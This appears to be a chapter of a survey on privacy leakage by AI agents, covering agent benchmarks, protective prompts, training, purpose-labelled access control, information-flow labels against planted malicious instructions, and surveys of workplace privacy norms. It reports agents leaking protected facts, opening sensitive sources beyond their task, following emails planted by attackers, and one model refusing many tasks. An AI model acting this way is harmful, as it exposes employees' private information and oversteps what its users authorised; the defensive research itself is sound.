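The models tested in CI-Work are now old. The fullest results for newer models come from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks in working copies of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A leak means that at least one protected fact reached someone who should not have had it.

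| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Google ADK | 98.2% | 92.5% | 98.5% |
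| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

In one case, a recruiting coordinator asks GPT-6 Astra to write an email updating an engineering manager on the status of each job candidate. The model finds a background check in the recruiter's notes and tells the manager that one applicant has disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017.

The experiments were designed to produce high rates. Guo and colleagues had a model reword the instructions to make oversharing more likely, for instance by asking for the source's exact wording, and they kept only the tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. Goel and Gurevych similarly searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and they warn against treating their rates as estimates for real use. The comparison between agents is more informative than the rates themselves. The software around a model can also affect leakage,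 so an employer cannot rely on a test of the model alone. Changing that software shifted leakage by 11 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 8 for GPT-6 Astra, but by only 4 for Kimi K3 and less than 1 for Grok 4.6.

A second set of results for Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the effect of selection. In *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) tested it on 986 sequences of about six errands each, with new mail and calendar entries arriving between errands. They also planted traps, but did not require that an earlier agent had fallen for them. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked on 10.5% of errands, compared with 94.4% of the tasks in *AgentCIScope*, but 47% of the sequences still contained at least one leak. For every model tested, at least 85% of the leaks came on errands that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only that the job is done will rarely notice a leak.

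The newest models in any of these tests date from September 2026, and the kinds of information they tend to leak matter for the staffing example. In *AgentCIScope*, agents leaked credit card details 17% of the time and American social security numbers 29%, but booking details 77% and personal preferences 85%. They leaked more from the calendar than from any other program. Agents seem to guard information that looks sensitive, and an old hotel booking or a calendar entry doesn't look sensitive until somebody combines it with other information.

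### What protective prompts gain and cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Fu and colleagues tried two prompts on GPT-5. One was a general instruction to withhold sensitive information. The other came from *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025). The version used on GPT-5 told the agent to consider the roles of the sender and recipient and whether each item was appropriate to share.

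| Prompt | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| General instruction | 9.0% | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Item-by-item reasoning | 9.0% | 22.1% | 84.9% |

The general instruction prevented about a quarter of the violations but lowered conveyance, the share of needed information that reached recipients, by twelve percentage points. Reasoning about each item prevented almost as many violations and lowered conveyance by eight points. An office would notice either drop, since recipients would miss between 15% and 19% of what they needed. With either method, more than a fifth of tasks would still contain a violation.

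Goel and Gurevych, by contrast, found that prompts reduced leakage and made agents more useful. The prompt that made agents most useful required them to name the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing. Among the scenarios that three models attempted, average leakage fell from 52% to 16%, while the share of scenarios in which the agents included everything necessary rose from 63% to 86%. This may be partly because these agents had more room to improve. GPT-5 already conveyed 93% of the essential items in CI-Work, whereas GPT-5.4, one of these three models, had been refusing many tasks.

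How specific the prompt is also seems to matter. Staab and colleagues found that a plain instruction to preserve privacy changed the share of clean errands by at most about three points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Loose Lips* reports an average reduction of 61% from a more detailed privacy prompt, but four of the seven models improved by no more than 0.2 points, so that average is hard to believe. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a more structured prompt, PrivacyChecker, which has the model describe every flow of information in a planned message by the theory's five parameters and then allow or withhold each one. On PrivacyLens, this reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 33% to 8%. In a version of the test with working tools, where leakage is generally higher, it reduced o3's leakage from 24% to 7% in tasks with two tools, but only from 29% to 17% in tasks with three.

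Staab and colleagues took this approach furthest with PrivacyFlow, a system that plans each errand before the agent acts, works out what each recipient already knows, and considers what they could infer from the new message. In a pilot, an agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review, although nobody had mentioned an audit. Across six models, this kind of planning reduced the number of errands with a leak by 53% to 80%.

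However, PrivacyFlow took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text with Gemini 3.8 Flash. That model's usefulness fell only a little, but DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.90 to 0.72. With GPT-5.4, the system asked the user for guidance on 89% of errands. The users were simulated and mostly approved what it proposed, as busy employees probably would after repeated requests.

### Training a model to withhold

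Lan and colleagues also tried to build discretion into the model through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. GPT-4 generated about 700 invented errands for them, each with some information that the errand requires and some that it rules out. The score for an answer is

```
reward = required keywords included / all required keywords
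       − restricted keywords included / all restricted keywords
```

or −1 if the answer ignores the prescribed format. An answer with three of four required keywords and one of four restricted ones earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Sharing everything earns 1 − 1 = 0, and sharing nothing also earns 0, so the model gains only by telling the two kinds apart.

Microsoft reports how four small models then performed on PrivacyLens, which was not used in training. Each cell gives the leakage rate, followed by a helpfulness score out of 3.

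| Model | Before | Reasoning prompt only | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% / 1.78 | 28.8% / 1.17 | 31.1% / 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% / 1.99 | 44.8% / 2.13 | 33.7% / 2.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% / 2.37 | 42.8% / 2.27 | 33.9% / 2.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% / 1.05 | 21.3% / 1.29 | 18.5% / 1.18 |

Training reduced leakage by about a third in three of the four models, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Llama did not improve, though it had leaked least to begin with and was the least helpful. This is a good result for so few examples, and an employer could in principle generate examples from its own rules. But the trained Mistral and Qwen models still leaked in about a third of cases, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

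The reward also depends on matching words, so it would not penalise a draft like the insurance form in KC and colleagues' example, which hinted at cancer without naming it.

### Opening the file and drawing the inference

An agent could get a perfect score on CI-Work and still base the staffing decision on an inferred illness. Suppose the task is to send a director a ranked list of candidates. The essential items are names and skills, and the sensitive ones are the travel claims and the parking request. The agent reads everything, infers an illness, ranks the employee low and sends only the list. Its leakage and violation rates are zero, and its conveyance rate is 100%.

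The experiments measure what an agent tells a recipient, and their design assumes that the agent has already read the sensitive material. In CI-Work, the simulated tools return sensitive items together with essential ones. Guo and colleagues deliberately put each protected fact in a document that the agent needs for its task. Staab and colleagues judge only actions that change something or communicate with somebody, so that they don't penalise reasoning that never reaches a recipient. These are sensible choices in a test of disclosure, since an agent can't show discretion about a fact it has never seen. But the results are therefore evidence about contextual integrity much more than about purpose limitation. Under purpose limitation, it already matters that a five-year-old travel claim reached the model for a staffing task, whether or not the agent discloses it.

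AgentDAM, a 2025 test of agents that use websites, comes somewhat closer. Guo and colleagues describe it as measuring whether an agent uses or discloses private information unnecessarily, which is a test of data minimisation. PrivacyFlow's planner records why each piece of information was collected and looks for uses beyond that purpose. However, its accompanying test does not score such uses and counts only facts that reach the wrong person.

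Researchers could measure use directly by having an agent rank the same candidates with and without the travel claims in the store, and counting how often the ranking changes. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for hotel and meal requests, but none of the disclosure tests here does so for a decision about an employee.

*GapLeak* (2026) is a rare experiment that also tracks which sources an agent opens. Its web agents had to complete a task without all the information they needed, and they turned to more sensitive sources instead of refusing or asking the user. One agent framework, Agent-E, did this at rates between 9.5% and 42% in four scenarios. Two defences reduced unauthorised disclosure in most scenarios by stopping agents from submitting sensitive information, but the agents still opened the sensitive sources and gathered what was in them.

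## Tests of technical limits on what agents may read and use

Protective prompts and training rely on the judgement of a model that may already have read the file. To enforce a purpose before the model reads a file, an organisation needs software outside the model that decides which files it receives. Database researchers designed such software more than twenty years ago.

### Attaching purposes to data

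*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a database store with each record the purposes the person had agreed to. Every query would also include a purpose. Before running a query, the database would check whether the user may see those fields for that purpose. While the query ran, it would hide any record that lacked that purpose. Afterwards, it would compare the results with what the user normally retrieves for that purpose.

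The example is an online bookshop. Alice has agreed to the use of her data only for her purchase, while Bob has also agreed to recommendations, so a query for recommendations returns Bob's books but not Alice's. Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, asks for card numbers and gets nothing, because only the charging software may see them. Mallory then asks for every customer's email address. Customer service needs email addresses, so the access rules allow the query. Only the final check can catch it, because customer service usually looks up fewer than 1,000 records a day, and only for open orders.

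This was a sketch, but LeFevre, Agrawal and colleagues later built privacy rules for individual database cells, as described in *Limiting Disclosure in Hippocratic Databases*. In their timing tests, the rules slowed the database only slightly.

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arranged purposes in a tree, so that permission for a general purpose covers the narrower ones below it. Each item of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. A request succeeds only if both of these conditions hold:

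```
declared purpose ∈ allowed purposes, plus everything below them
declared purpose ∉ prohibited purposes, plus everything above or below them
```

If a customer's address may not serve email marketing, a request for plain "marketing" fails too, since marketing could include email.

The weak point of this design is that users declare their own purpose, and the system checks only that their role permits it. A manager who both approves expenses and plans projects could declare "expense repayment", open the 2021 travel claims and use them for staffing, and the software could not detect this. According to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), such systems usually treat purposes as identifiers with no defined meaning.

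### What makes an action serve a purpose

In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing argue that an action is for a purpose if someone chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The action need not succeed, so a doctor who sends an X-ray to a specialist is acting for treatment even if the specialist finds nothing. Sending the X-ray also counts if the doctor could have ordered a scan instead, because the action need not be the only option. But it must contribute something to the purpose. If the X-ray already makes the diagnosis obvious, sending it on is redundant and therefore not for diagnosis.

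A study of 187 people tested this definition using a hospital rule that staff may share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker planned only to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker planned only to save money and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. Most people therefore judged by the plan, although the questions described the plans explicitly and may have drawn attention to them.

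Tschantz and colleagues automate an audit by describing the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states and actions, the chance that each action leads to each state, and a reward for how well an action serves the purpose. Software works out the best plans for the permitted purpose and compares them with the person's logged actions. If an action fits none of these plans, the person broke the rule. The audit is inconclusive if the action fits a plan, because someone with another motive could have done the same thing.

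If the employer allows travel claims to be used only for repayment, an auditor could show that the staffing agent broke the rule by opening claims settled five years ago, because no sensible plan for repaying expenses involves them. Misuse of the calendar is harder to show, because opening it fits a plan to check availability and the log looks the same whether or not the agent also inferred an illness.

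This definition seems well suited to an AI agent, because an agent starts from a written goal and often writes out its plan. But it may let the agent read too much. In one worked example, a doctor can open records in a regional system, including those of patients they will probably never treat. Where the chance of seeing a particular patient was 1 in 10,000, reading that patient's record counted as treatment only if it would help about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature. Speculative reading is hard to justify because the doctor's time is limited. An agent can read an extra file in almost no time, so its best plan for ranking staff might be to open everything about everyone in case something helps. An employer would have to add a penalty for each file opened, or apply data minimisation separately.

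The method also needs a model of the situation. On a small laptop, one audit took up to 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes for one with 16,250. Computers are faster now, but somebody would still have to model an office as a set of states and rewards.

### Checking whether an agent used what it read

A year later, the same researchers turned from actions to the use of information. The main example in Tschantz, Datta and Wing's *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender. It chooses between three advertisements with these values to the network:

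| Advertisement | Shown to a woman | Shown to a man | Average if gender is unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that ignores gender should show everyone advertisement B. If it shows a woman advertisement A, an auditor can conclude that it did not plan as though it were ignorant of her gender. The auditor does not need to see how the network made its decision.

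An employer could apply the same idea to the staffing agent by having it rank the candidates with and without the travel claims. Tschantz and colleagues had to work from observed behaviour because the party under audit might be a person, whose decision cannot be rerun with different information. An AI agent can be rerun, and the employer would need to do so many times because a language model's answers vary. The comparison would still miss the agent's use of an illness that it can infer equally well from other files, since removing the claims would leave the ranking unchanged.

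People also act for several purposes at once, and Tschantz, Datta and Wing could not fully account for this in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011). Their example is a traveller who could drive to either of two events but must fly to attend both, so neither host can easily say which flight was for its own event. They suggest that purpose may work better as a guide for writing concrete internal rules than as a requirement to enforce directly. For example, a hospital might forbid doctors to refer patients to their own private practices. A similar rule would bar staffing agents from the expenses system.

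### Passing on only what a task needs

The simplest limit on an agent is to filter its search results by the user's permissions. This makes the agent only slightly less useful, but it removes nothing in the staffing example, because the manager is allowed to open every record.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) added a second language model as a gatekeeper. Before the agent talks to an outsider, the gatekeeper reads the user's task and personal data and passes on only the data the task needs. The outsider cannot influence that choice, because the gatekeeper never receives the outsider's messages. If the agent needs more data, it has to ask the user.

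Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the gatekeeper with invented profiles, each with 26 fields such as medication and favourite food, on tasks like booking a restaurant table. Without the gatekeeper, an agent running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the private data when outsiders asked plainly, but only 45% when an outsider invented an emergency, such as an alien invasion. With the gatekeeper, it withheld 97% under the same attack, and the researchers report only a small loss of usefulness.

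A document store is much harder to divide than a profile. A gatekeeper can drop a profile's "medication" field, but an email about a project deadline may mention a colleague's operation in its last line. The published prompt also instructs the gatekeeper to consider each field separately, not to check what several harmless fields might reveal together.

More recent work on disclosure uses the purpose of a request to help select what to share. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) describes a system that stores information about a person as a network of linked facts. Before disclosing anything, the system checks the requester's relationship to the person and the purpose of the request, then looks for the smallest part of the network that is enough to meet the request. This is closer to purpose limitation than a permission filter is, but an employer would first have to convert its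 old mail into such a network.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) argues that software should also be able to control what an answer reveals, whereas older systems only allow or deny access. For example, a staffing agent that needs to know whether someone is free between March and June could get that answer without seeing any appointments in the calendar.

### Writing a policy for each task

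*Sapien* (2026) explains why fixed rules work poorly for general-purpose agents. The only purpose anyone can set in advance for such an agent is to do what the user asks, which is as unhelpfully broad as "helping staff work".

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, instead have a language model write a new policy for every task. The model receives the user's request and trusted background, such as folder names, but not the contents of emails, in which an attacker could hide instructions. It then lists the tool calls the agent may make, with conditions and reasons. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy lets the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to company addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. Ordinary code then checks each step against the policy, so the agent cannot override it with a persuasive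 argument.

They compared this with fixed policies on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, and planted an email asking for security messages to be forwarded to another employee:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

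With the task-specific policy, the agent completed two fewer tasks out of 20, partly because the policy blocked steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before filling it. The policy still allowed forwarding when the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. The result is promising, but it comes from a small prototype and a single planted email, and the test covered sending rather than reading.

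The same method could limit what an agent reads. Given the instruction to staff a project, the policy writer could allow the calendar and the project folders and forbid the folder called "Expenses 2021". But it would have to decide without seeing the files' contents, so it might let the agent read a travel claim saved under "Misc". Tsai and Bagdasarian also acknowledge that a policy's quality is limited by how well the model understands the user's preferences and social norms.

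Other designs change when the policy is written or what it covers. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) has developers prepare policies in advance for each kind of user intent, which makes the policies easier to check but requires someone to foresee the intents. *Sapien* keeps the policy writer but, because rules about single tool calls are too loose, lets its rules depend on earlier steps. For example, a rule might let an agent open the calendar or the travel claims, but not one after the other.

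Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different plans for the same goal can need different permissions. A staffing agent could rank people using only project reports or using everything the company holds about them. An employer that approves the goal hasn't necessarily approved both plans, and an agent that finishes the job may still have exceeded its authority.

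### Labels that follow data

A policy that checks only which files an agent opens does not track their contents once the agent has copied them into a summary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a Microsoft system called FIDES. Every piece of data has a label that records who may read it and whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything in its prompt. Before the agent sends a message, fixed code compares the message's label with the list of recipients.

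When the agent combines two files, only people who may read both may read the result:

```
readers of file x:              {A, B, C}
readers of file y:              {B, C, D}
readers of anything from both:  {B, C}
```

This rule is good for preventing leaks to outsiders, but in the staffing example it permits the ranking, because the manager is allowed to read the travel claims, the parking request and the calendar.

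The result changes if the labels list purposes instead of readers. According to Tschantz and colleagues' 2011 report, Hayati and Abadi had already shown how to label the inputs and code of ordinary programs in this way. For the staffing agent, the labels might be:

```
travel claims:     {repayment, tax audit}
parking request:   {parking}
calendar:          {meetings, staffing}
all three:         { }
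```

The combined data have no permitted purpose, so the software would block the ranking. It would also do so if the prompt had accidentally included a single irrelevant line from a travel claim, and the agent would then have to start again.

FIDES reduces this problem by keeping restricted data out of the main model's prompt. The agent can pass a hidden passage from one tool to another without reading it, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. The answer can be restricted to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules for such short answers, because an attacker can hardly fit instructions into them. This would be a mistake for privacy, because even a yes or no to "Is this employee ill?" reveals health information.

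They tested FIDES on 97 tasks in four simulated settings, and separately with malicious instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o as the model, the agents completed these shares of the tasks when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
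| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Averaged over the four settings, the completion rate fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. A better model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and models at the end of 2026 are far more capable than o1. Some of the loss is intended, however, because the policy is meant to block tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file.

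The experiment measured protection against malicious instructions and included no cases in which someone used a file for the wrong purpose. The loss of usefulness from purpose labels could be larger or smaller in a real office, depending mostly on how often a good answer draws on files from several systems.

### One request in a purpose-labelled store

These designs can be combined. Suppose the manager asks for a ranking of candidates for the two-year project. Before the agent searches, separate software derives the purpose "project staffing" from the request and attaches it to every query, so the agent cannot switch to "repayment" halfway through. This closes the gap in the 2005 design. In the employer's purpose tree, staffing comes under "planning work".

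| Record | Permitted purposes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel claims, 2021 | Repayment, tax audit | Blocked |
| Parking request, 2022 | Parking | Blocked |
| Calendar | Planning work | Returned |
| Project report, 2019 | Planning work | Returned |
| Handover notes | Planning work | Returned |
| Project plan, 2024 | Planning work | Returned |

The store withholds the travel claims and the parking request but still returns the report showing the employee's relevant experience. Of the three clues to illness, only the calendar entries remain, so with the invented figures used earlier, the probability of illness would fall from 71% to 11%.

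Suppose the calendar shows a private appointment every third Tuesday, the handover notes show colleagues covering for the employee on the two days after each one, and the 2024 project plan shows reduced hours from March to August. Together, these records suggest chemotherapy. Each record is correctly labelled, because it is about who was available for work and when, and their combined label still permits use for staffing, so the manager may read all of them. A gatekeeper that checked them one at a time would probably pass them on, and a policy written for the task would probably allow them, because they are meant for planning projects.

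Access rules control which files the agent can read, but no file here states that the employee has cancer. The employer can make the diagnosis harder to infer by releasing less, for instance by giving the agent only the employee's future availability. That would hide the old appointments but not the handover notes, which the agent might reasonably consult to see what the employee has worked on.

### Why auditing for inferences is hard

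Researchers found a simpler version of this problem in statistical databases, which let people query data about groups while keeping individual records secret. Suppose a manager asks for the total sick leave of a team of eight and gets 41 days, then asks for the total for seven of them and gets 12. Both totals are for groups, but the manager can subtract one from the other to learn that the eighth person took 29 days.

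Agrawal and colleagues list the defences that researchers had developed by 2002. A database could limit the overlap between successive queries, add random noise to the answers, or record every answer and check whether a new one would reveal a secret. The last defence is feasible for totals because the secrets are known entries in a table, so the database can calculate what the answers reveal about them.

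With ordinary documents, the auditor has no list of secrets and no formula for deriving them. A reader can infer chemotherapy from the calendar, the notes and the plan only by knowing that patients often have it in three-week cycles. A language model can use this fact, and the manager may know other things that appear in no file. The inference is also only probable, so somebody has to decide how likely an illness must be before the software intervenes.

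An employer could forbid particular combinations of records. Zhou and Zhang's system, Bounded Agents, keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, but its guarantee holds only if somebody has written adequate restrictions. That is hard to do, because one employee with 1,000 files has more than 166 million possible combinations of three. Looking for unusual behaviour, as the Hippocratic database would, does not help much either. Mallory stood out by requesting thousands of addresses, but the staffing agent needs only three ordinary files, and its searches differ from one task to the next.

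Another language model could read the retrieved passages and judge whether they reveal something sensitive, but to catch even some cases it would have to infer the illness itself. If the software then withholds calendars only for employees whose records suggest an illness, the manager can identify those employees by their missing calendars. To prevent this, the software would have to withhold the same records for everybody, including the many employees about whom they reveal nothing. A filter on the agent's answer, such as Microsoft's filter on judgements about employees, acts even later, and a ranked list of names contains no statement about health for it to remove.

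### Deleting files instead

If the employer deletes the handover notes and the old calendar entries, no agent can combine them with anything. Deletion applies to every later task and every user, and nobody has to foresee the inference, identify the purpose of a search or trust a model's judgement. The Hippocratic database included a component that would delete each record at the end of the longest period any of its purposes required. Alice's order would be deleted after a month, while Bob's would be kept for ten years because he had agreed to recommendations.

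Deletion also prevents every good use of a file. A purpose-labelled store can withhold the 2019 project report from one task and supply it to another, but if the report is deleted, the employee loses the evidence of relevant experience. The British business department's painless clear-out is little evidence of what an organisation loses when it deletes an only copy, because most of the material in the department's libraries was old versions of files that still existed.

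Deleting a record completely is hard. Agrawal and colleagues noted that it can survive in logs and in the copies a database keeps for recovery. An agent adds more places to check, including the search index and any notes it has saved. Zhou and Zhang warn that a cached result can remain after access to its source ends. If an agent has written "limited availability for health reasons" in a planning file, deleting the calendar will not remove that note.

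If the employer must keep the 2021 travel claims for tax reasons, it can follow regulators' advice to catalogue and separate data by moving them to a system that staffing agents cannot search. This works because expenses have little to do with staffing. Old calendars and handover notes belong with the planning records, so the employer can't separate them this way and has to choose between keeping what is still useful in them and removing what they reveal.

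## Surveys of which reuse people accept

An employer that keeps expense records out of staffing searches is guessing what its staff would accept. Contextual integrity depends on whether an information flow fits the norms of its setting, and the European compatibility test depends partly on what a reasonable person in the employee's position would expect. Researchers have tried to measure these norms and expectations, mostly by asking people to rate short invented scenarios called vignettes.

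### How a vignette survey works

A direct question such as "How sensitive is your health information?" leaves respondents to imagine who will see the information and why. Two people who agree about whether surgeons and insurers should see it may still answer differently if one pictures a surgeon and the other an insurer. In a vignette survey, researchers write a scenario with blanks, fill the blanks at random from fixed lists, and ask each respondent to rate many versions.

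In *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023) used a scenario template with five blanks: who uses the data, what kind of data they use, how much of it, what they infer from it, and for what purpose. The blanks had 6, 8, 3, 6 and 8 possible entries, which makes 6,912 scenarios. Removing the unrealistic ones left 5,232, and each respondent rated 32. Because the entries vary independently, the researchers can estimate how much each one matters. If every scenario about a personnel department also involved emails, they couldn't tell which of the two worried people.

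The simplest analysis treats a rating as a sum:

```
rating = average + effect of recipient + effect of record + effect of purpose
         + respondent's own leniency + chance
```

For purpose limitation, this sum leaves out something important. Suppose staff rate four scenarios from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable), with these invented averages:

| Record | Used to check expenses | Used to staff a project |
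| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel claim | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Project report | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Changing the purpose to staffing lowers the rating for the travel claim by 2.4 and raises the rating for the project report by 1.6, so the average over both records falls by only 0.4. Because purpose limitation depends on whether a use fits the record, a survey also has to estimate the effects of combinations of record and purpose, which takes many more ratings.

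### What changes people's judgements

Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used vignettes to check two older kinds of survey. One asks people how sensitive types of information are, and the other sorts the public into Alan Westin's privacy "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and "unconcerned". A sample of 569 people rated how well scenarios with different recipients and uses met their privacy expectations.

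The ratings for sensitive information depended heavily on who received it and what they did with it. Westin's categories mattered little by comparison, and even the "unconcerned" rated the scenarios, on average, as not meeting their expectations. This counts against an employer's rule that locks the medical folder but lets an agent read everything else for any purpose, because the rule is based only on the type of information.

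The same two researchers then asked people about records that are already public, such as voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. The Future of Privacy Forum's digest *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017) reports the results. Respondents considered marital status easy to find, but still thought it wrong to look it up in some circumstances. They rejected every scenario in which the information came from a data broker, even though they knew it was available in public records. People under 35 were more critical than older respondents of using brokers or online government records instead of asking the person directly.

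These findings are closely relevant to dormant files because they suggest that people don't accept a use just because the search has become easy. In the staffing example, the manager could have asked the employee whether they were free for two years. Staff may well object to an agent that works out the answer from old files, even if the manager has always been allowed to open them. The comparison isn't exact, since respondents may have been reacting to brokers in general, and an employer's use of its own archive may seem less objectionable.

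Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that access to public records should not be all or nothing. Their suggestions include checking a user's role, granting different levels of privilege and requiring a commitment to limited purposes. The last of these resembles the purpose labels that database researchers have proposed. Restricting access also has drawbacks. In *Sunlight or sunburn*, Munson and colleagues found a tension between privacy and transparency in people's attitudes to online records of campaign contributions and property sales.

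*Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* (Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton) found that Facebook users' comfort with researchers using their data depended on the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose, and whether users were aware of the data collection. The last factor applies to the staffing example, because the employee did not know about the agent's search.

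### Questions about employers

In May 2019, 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people rated Vitak and colleagues' scenarios of data use on five-point scales. The possible users of the data included a personnel department. Other elements of the scenarios included emails, a person's "full history", inferences about mental state or sexual orientation, and the purpose of increasing productivity. Appropriateness ratings averaged 1.70 in the United States and 1.72 in the Netherlands, and concern ratings averaged 4.20 and 3.95, respectively.

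These averages cover police forces, doctors and advertising agencies as well as employers, so they don't show how people rate employers alone. They also depend on the mix of scenarios, and a list with more benign uses would have produced milder ratings. The researchers based their main analysis on concern because "appropriate" has no direct Dutch translation and the word they chose instead emphasises legality. Anyone measuring norms across the EU would face this translation problem repeatedly.

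Vignettes also have to state the inference, for example "infer your sexual orientation", so respondents can judge only the inferences that researchers thought of. Surveys are therefore weakest on inferences that are hard to foresee, such as an illness inferred from rail fares.

Surveys of employees about workplace AI may not ask about reuse. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 25 employees answered questions about an AI search function in a personnel tool, including how easy, helpful and trustworthy they found the system. The sample was too small and uneven to be representative. Even a large survey of this kind would not show which reuse employees accept, because an employee can like getting quick answers about holiday rules and still object to a manager's agent reading their old travel claims.

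### When an agent passes the information on

People may judge a disclosure differently when software makes it. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 169 Americans and 60 scenarios, such as someone telling a friend about another friend's family crisis. Each participant took the role of sender, recipient or subject, and was told that either a person or that person's AI agent was sending the message. For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected each of nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability.

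Using an agent made people less tolerant of identifying details, but it did not lower acceptance in every case. When senders shared their own information, recipients accepted the fully identified versions 28 to 30 percentage points less often if an agent sent them. When senders shared somebody else's information, the drop was 13 to 15 points, and recipients became more willing to accept detailed messages that identified nobody. People whose information someone else was sharing showed no significant change in acceptance for any version.

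Individuals differed widely. Two people who saw the same scenario in the same role, with the same kind of sender, agreed on only 59% of the messages, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This seems to conflict with Martin and Nissenbaum's finding that people with different general attitudes to privacy share a view of what counts as a violation.

The two findings are compatible if people respond to the same details but differ in how much they will accept. When the information was about somebody else, participants with a low need for privacy accepted 71% of the messages that identified nobody and 25% of those that fully identified the person. Participants with a high need for privacy accepted 72% and 15%. Identifying the person lowered acceptance in both groups by much more than the groups differed from each other.

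An employer could therefore use survey averages to write a default rule, and the law's reasonable person is also a kind of average. But a default will still expose some employees to uses they find intolerable, so those employees would need a way to object. An employer should also be cautious about applying these figures, because the researchers deliberately chose scenarios that break privacy norms and asked about passing information on rather than using it in a decision.

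### Stated views, resignation and majorities

Critics of privacy surveys argue that behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, because people who say they care about privacy still join loyalty schemes and post on social media. Martin and Nissenbaum reply that the survey questions were too vague to predict behaviour, because they didn't specify who would receive the data or how it would be used. *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* adds that what consumers do in a market may not show whether they approve of a firm's conduct.

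Behaviour at work is especially poor evidence of which reuse people accept, because employees file travel claims to be repaid, whatever they think of other uses of the data. Their stated views can also mislead. Staff who cannot refuse a system may stop objecting to it, and those answering their own employer's questionnaire may worry about who will read it. Vitak and colleagues measured "privacy fatalism", the belief that privacy no longer exists, and found averages of 2.88 out of 5 among Dutch respondents and 2.41 among Americans. If resigned people report lower expectations of privacy, a legal standard based on expectations may protect them less.

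A majority can also accept something unfair. Suppose 80% of a company's staff approve of an agent that uses sickness records to decide who gets demanding projects. Most of them are healthy and would benefit, while the colleagues who would lose out are too few to change the result. The employer can learn from a survey that the practice would surprise few people, but whether it is fair to the minority is a moral question that surveying more people wouldn't settle.

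Most of the evidence is also American. The Dutch sample is an exception, as is Gerdon (2024), *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, which reports an experiment in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. As its title suggests, the experiment concerned uses that benefit the public, which are easier to defend than a private employer's staffing list.

### People checking an agent's drafts

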